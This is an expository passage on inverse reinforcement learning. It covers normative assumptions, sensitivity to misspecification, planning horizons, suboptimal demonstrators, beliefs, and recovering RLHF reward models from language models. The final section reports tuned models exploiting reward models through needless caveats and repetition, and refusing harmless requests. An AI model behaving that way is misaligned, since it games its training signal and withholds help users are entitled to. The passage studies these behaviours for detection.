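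People judge each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about plausible goals and reasonable behaviour that observation alone cannot supply. Several IRL methods build in such assumptions. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman infer preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. Another approach starts with a planner that is rational apart from noise, then adapts it to a demonstrator with systematic faults.

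A learner's assumption about how rational buyers are can change what it infers from a purchase. If a manipulative advert leads people to buy a product, a learner that assumes they are rational infers that they wanted it, while one that allows for lapses in rationality can infer that the advert led them away from what they wanted.

How a demonstrator makes decisions can also be evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. These two rewards are opposites, but both explain the call. Alice wants the money if her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and wants to flatter Bob if it uses his manner and calls when she expects to lose. But telling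 which procedure she uses requires knowing what its variables stand for, which is hard when the procedure is in a human brain.

### When small errors matter

Every IRL algorithm contains a model of how behaviour follows from reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how wrong this model can be before the recovered reward is wrong too. It measures the error in the reward with a STARC distance, scaled here from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

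For soft-optimal models, an error is harmless if the demonstrator behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward close to the true one. This condition holds when the algorithm assumes the wrong level of randomness in the demonstrator's behavior. For example, if the entropy bonus has a true weight of 2 and the algorithm assumes 1, the recovered reward is half the true one, apart from the usual ambiguities, and still ranks all policies correctly.

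Errors in the discount can do much more damage. Suppose the demonstrator in the three-state example wants only to reach G and has a discount of 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.89. The learner may return this reward:

- −17.8 for going from A,
- 0 for staying in A,
- 21 for entering G,
- 2.2 for staying in B.

The recovered reward is the original reward plus shaping with a potential of −20 on B, so at a discount of 0.89 it explains the demonstrator's behavior perfectly. At the demonstrator's real discount of 0.9, however, staying in B forever is worth 22 under this reward and entering G is worth 21, so the demonstrator should have stayed in B.

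A smaller error in the discount needs a larger potential to have the same effect, but the data don't limit the potential's size. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5. Their theorem covers optimal and soft-optimal demonstrators in every environment where actions make some difference.

They prove the same for errors in the transition probabilities. Suppose the learner believes that an action leads to states X and Y with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for reaching X and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for reaching Y then leaves the action's expected reward unchanged by the learner's estimate. If the true probability of X is 51%, the change actually raises the expected reward by 20.

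Even with a correct model, the recovered reward can be bad if the observed policy is slightly off. In the three-state example, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for entering G are opposites, but a soft-optimal demonstrator's probability of going from B differs between them by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Telling the two rewards apart would take hundreds of thousands of recorded choices.

These are worst cases, and they depend on a learner that may return almost any reward. When the reward for "stay" is fixed at zero and the demonstrator goes from B with probability 0.9, assuming a discount of 0.89 instead of 0.9 lowers the computed reward for entering G from 22.9 to 20.8. This error is small, and an agent trained on the resulting reward would still go to G. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must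 still contain the true reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied the same problem in 2022. Skalse and Abate describe that analysis as assuming that a single reward fits the data best. Many of the results also require the likelihood to be strongly log-concave, which means that its logarithm curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Under that condition, a small error in the likelihood's slope moves the best-fitting reward only slightly. The condition fails when the reward can be shaped, because adding a potential changes the reward but not the likelihood. A reward with a few well-chosen features may satisfy it, although Hong and colleagues leave open how often it holds. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring the error by the ordinary distance between rewards, because 0.01 and −0.01 are very close by that measure despite having opposite signs.

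### Computational shortcuts as claims about people

A short planning horizon saves computation, but it also models the demonstrator as someone who does not look far ahead. A one-step planner suits a demonstrator who looks only one step ahead, and full planning would misrepresent that person. When the demonstrator plans far ahead, a one-step planner is only an approximation, and it makes stops along the way look like goals.

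Suppose a person in the three-state example wants to reach G but considers only the next step. Like the depth-1 planner, this person has no reason to leave A and picks an action there at random. With a reward of 1 for entering G and 0 for staying, an algorithm that assumes optimal long-term planning accounts for this random choice by inferring a reward of −0.9 for going from A to B. This penalty exactly cancels the value of getting closer to G, but the person doesn't dislike moving to B. A model that assumes one-step planning fits the same behaviour with the true reward.

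Other shortcuts rely on similar assumptions about the demonstrator. The 2008 taxi study compared each driver's route only with a fixed class of good routes, which amounts to assuming that drivers never consider the rest. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman, Shah and Dragan found that a wrong assumption about the available options can be catastrophic. Merging two places on a map means assuming that the demonstrator treats them alike. A warm start requires no such assumption because it doesn't change the solution.

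A learner can infer the demonstrator's planning depth instead of fixing it in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Hula and colleagues on simple economic games, in which players estimate their opponents' planning depth and impulsiveness. A model can also limit attention instead of depth. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model by Hoiles and colleagues in which learning the state of the world has a cost. The method tests whether a person's choices fit such a model and recovers both the reward and the cost of information.

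*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers several demonstrators who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. In one example, some intensive care doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others, which the paper interprets as a smaller discount factor.

Each extra demonstrator adds an equation for every state and action but only one unknown value per state and one unknown discount. The data therefore rule out more combinations of reward and discounts as the number of demonstrators grows. If the assumed discounts are wrong, there may be no reward that explains every demonstrator's behavior, or there may be exactly one, up to a constant, which may not be the true reward.

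Yao and colleagues tested this on three small tasks with exactly known soft-optimal policies, trying every combination of discounts in steps of 0.01. With three demonstrators, a reward could fit only under the true discounts. With two demonstrators in the simplest task, exactly one reward fit under every combination, so a perfect fit did not show that the discounts were right. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

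Inferring the demonstrators' discount factors means solving IRL again for each combination of values. With three demonstrators and values tried in steps of 0.01, there are about a million combinations. Instead of trying them all, Yao and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial using the results of earlier ones. In the simplest task, it converged within 100 trials for a linear programming method and within 50 for a maximum entropy method.

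The linear programming method learned discounts of about 0, 0.35 and 1 in that task, which were in the right order but did not match the true values. Its rewards still generalised well in all three tasks, so a learner may not need exact discounts to find a useful reward.

The assumption that all demonstrators share a reward matters more for interpretation. A doctor who removes ventilators early may plan as far ahead as other doctors but care more about the patient's comfort. The model would represent this difference in values as a short planning horizon.

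### Learning from people who do not act optimally

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask only for an upper bound on how much return each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy, instead of modelling how people make mistakes. A reward remains a candidate if every demonstrator's loss under it is within the declared bound.

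When the transitions are known, these conditions are linear in the reward and an auxiliary value function. A linear program can therefore impose them all at once, without solving a planning problem for each candidate reward. To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all states and actions.

Adding a demonstrator can only remove candidate rewards. It is certain to remove some if the declared bound is smaller than the share of time the new demonstrator spends on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already covered. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and a new one spends 20% of its time on other pairs, a bound below 0.004 guarantees that some candidates are removed. This is a strict requirement, although rewards that sum to 1 are also small on average.

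Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees for recovering rewards under which the truly optimal policy is optimal. The first applies when a weighted mixture of the demonstrators visits states and actions about as often as an optimal demonstrator would, and their declared bounds are small. The second applies when the demonstrators are varied enough that, for every seriously wrong reward, at least one would exceed the declared bound, even if none is close to optimal.

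They also construct cases in which their error bound is as small as desired while maximum entropy and ranking methods remain wrong by a fixed amount. Maximum likelihood tends to assign high reward to whatever people do often, including mistakes that many of them share.

This all depends on the declared bounds being correct. Suppose a person in the three-state example wants to reach G but stays in A because they wrongly believe the way from B is blocked. This person loses a return of 0.9, so a declared bound below 0.9 excludes the true reward. The bound is a normative assumption, because whoever sets it has to judge how badly the person is doing before knowing what the person wants. Even when the bounds are correct, the set of candidate rewards always includes one that is equal for all states and actions, so the method needs another rule for choosing among them.

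### Preferences and beliefs

The person who thinks the way is blocked has an ordinary goal but a false belief. An algorithm that uses the real transitions cannot represent that belief, so with the reward for "stay" fixed at zero, it infers that reaching G has no value for this person.

Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour alone cannot separate the reward, the discount and the demonstrator's beliefs about what actions do, because there are too many unknowns. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, a soft-optimal policy provides 49,152 independent numbers, while unrestricted beliefs about every transition involve more than a billion unknowns.

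Economists usually solve this by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Methods that learn from recorded transitions implicitly make the same assumption. GenPQR and GLADIUS, for instance, treat what happened next in the recordings as what the demonstrator expected. They save computation by not building a model of the environment, but they still assume that the demonstrator had an accurate one.

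If the reward is known, the demonstrator's beliefs can be inferred from their choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assume that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the players' serve directions then show how they think each direction affects their chances of winning. Anderson and colleagues argue that distorted beliefs explain why the players serve suboptimally. Ordinary IRL, given the same serves and the real probabilities, would have to attribute the errors to noise or to a preference for certain directions.

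An experimenter can also change what people know. If the person in A learns that the way is open and then walks to G, a false belief explains why they didn't go before much better than a lack of interest does.

Such evidence is still unusual in IRL. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring rewards from people with limited rationality, or on whether their mistakes come from poor planning or false beliefs. They point out that the program AlphaZero beats every human at chess, so people clearly do not optimise perfectly even when the goal is known.

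### Rewards recovered from language models

Language models are an unusual test case because researchers can know the reward that shaped their behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then tune the language model to score highly on it while staying close to the original model. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover that reward using only the language model's responses from before and after tuning.

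They treat a whole response y to a prompt x as a single action. There are no later states, so there is no planning problem to solve. If tuning has reached its optimum, the reward is

r(x, y) = β · log[ π_tuned(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ] + a constant for each prompt,

where β is the weight on staying close to the starting model. The constant plays the part that V plays in ordinary IRL.

Beigi and colleagues avoid computing the constant by training a separate reward network to compare responses to the same prompt. For each prompt, the network scores one response from the tuned model and four from the starting model, and learns to score the tuned model's response highest. The constant cancels in this comparison. The loss does not include β, so the scale of the recovered reward is arbitrary.

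Tests of the method used five known reward models, with Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, as the starting point. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives at least 0.89 for every case. The two rewards ranked a pair of responses in the same order 84% to 88% of the time. The top tenth of responses under one reward overlapped with the top tenth under the other by 89% to 93%.

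Training on two highly correlated rewards can still produce different policies. Most of the correlation comes from typical responses, while training pushes the model towards the highest-scoring ones, where a few errors can matter a lot. Beigi and colleagues therefore trained new models on the recovered rewards, from the same starting point as the originals. The new models performed nearly as well. A GPT-4 judge preferred their responses to the originals' 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

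In a comparison of methods, the average true reward was 2.15 for the starting model, 4.41 for the retrained model and 4.55 for the original tuned model, so retraining recovered 94% of the original gain. But the KL divergence from the original tuned model fell only from 0.046 to 0.024, so the retrained model still responded somewhat differently. Direct preference optimisation, which tunes a model on preferred responses without a separate reward network, matched the original slightly better. Retraining in the original setting does not test whether the reward would work in other settings.

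The explicit reward is more useful for finding flaws. Beigi and colleagues split the network's score into features and looked for ones that were unusually strong in responses known to exploit the reward model. For a reward model that favoured long answers, they found 22 such features, including needless caveats and repetition. In another test, penalising the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each problem, so it is less suited to finding problems nobody has anticipated.

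The recovered reward describes only how tuning changed the model's responses, not the model's own aims. If the starting model already flattered users and tuning left that unchanged, flattery cancels out of the ratio and gets no reward. The data also cover only the sampled prompts, so two models that respond identically to those prompts would give the same recovered reward, even if they behaved differently in other situations or produced the same responses for different reasons.

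The features do not settle this either, because they come from the separate reward network and not from the language model. They identify properties that distinguish the tuned model's text. To find out whether the model represents those properties as goals, researchers would have to examine its internal workings, and they would then face the same difficulty as with Alice's variables.
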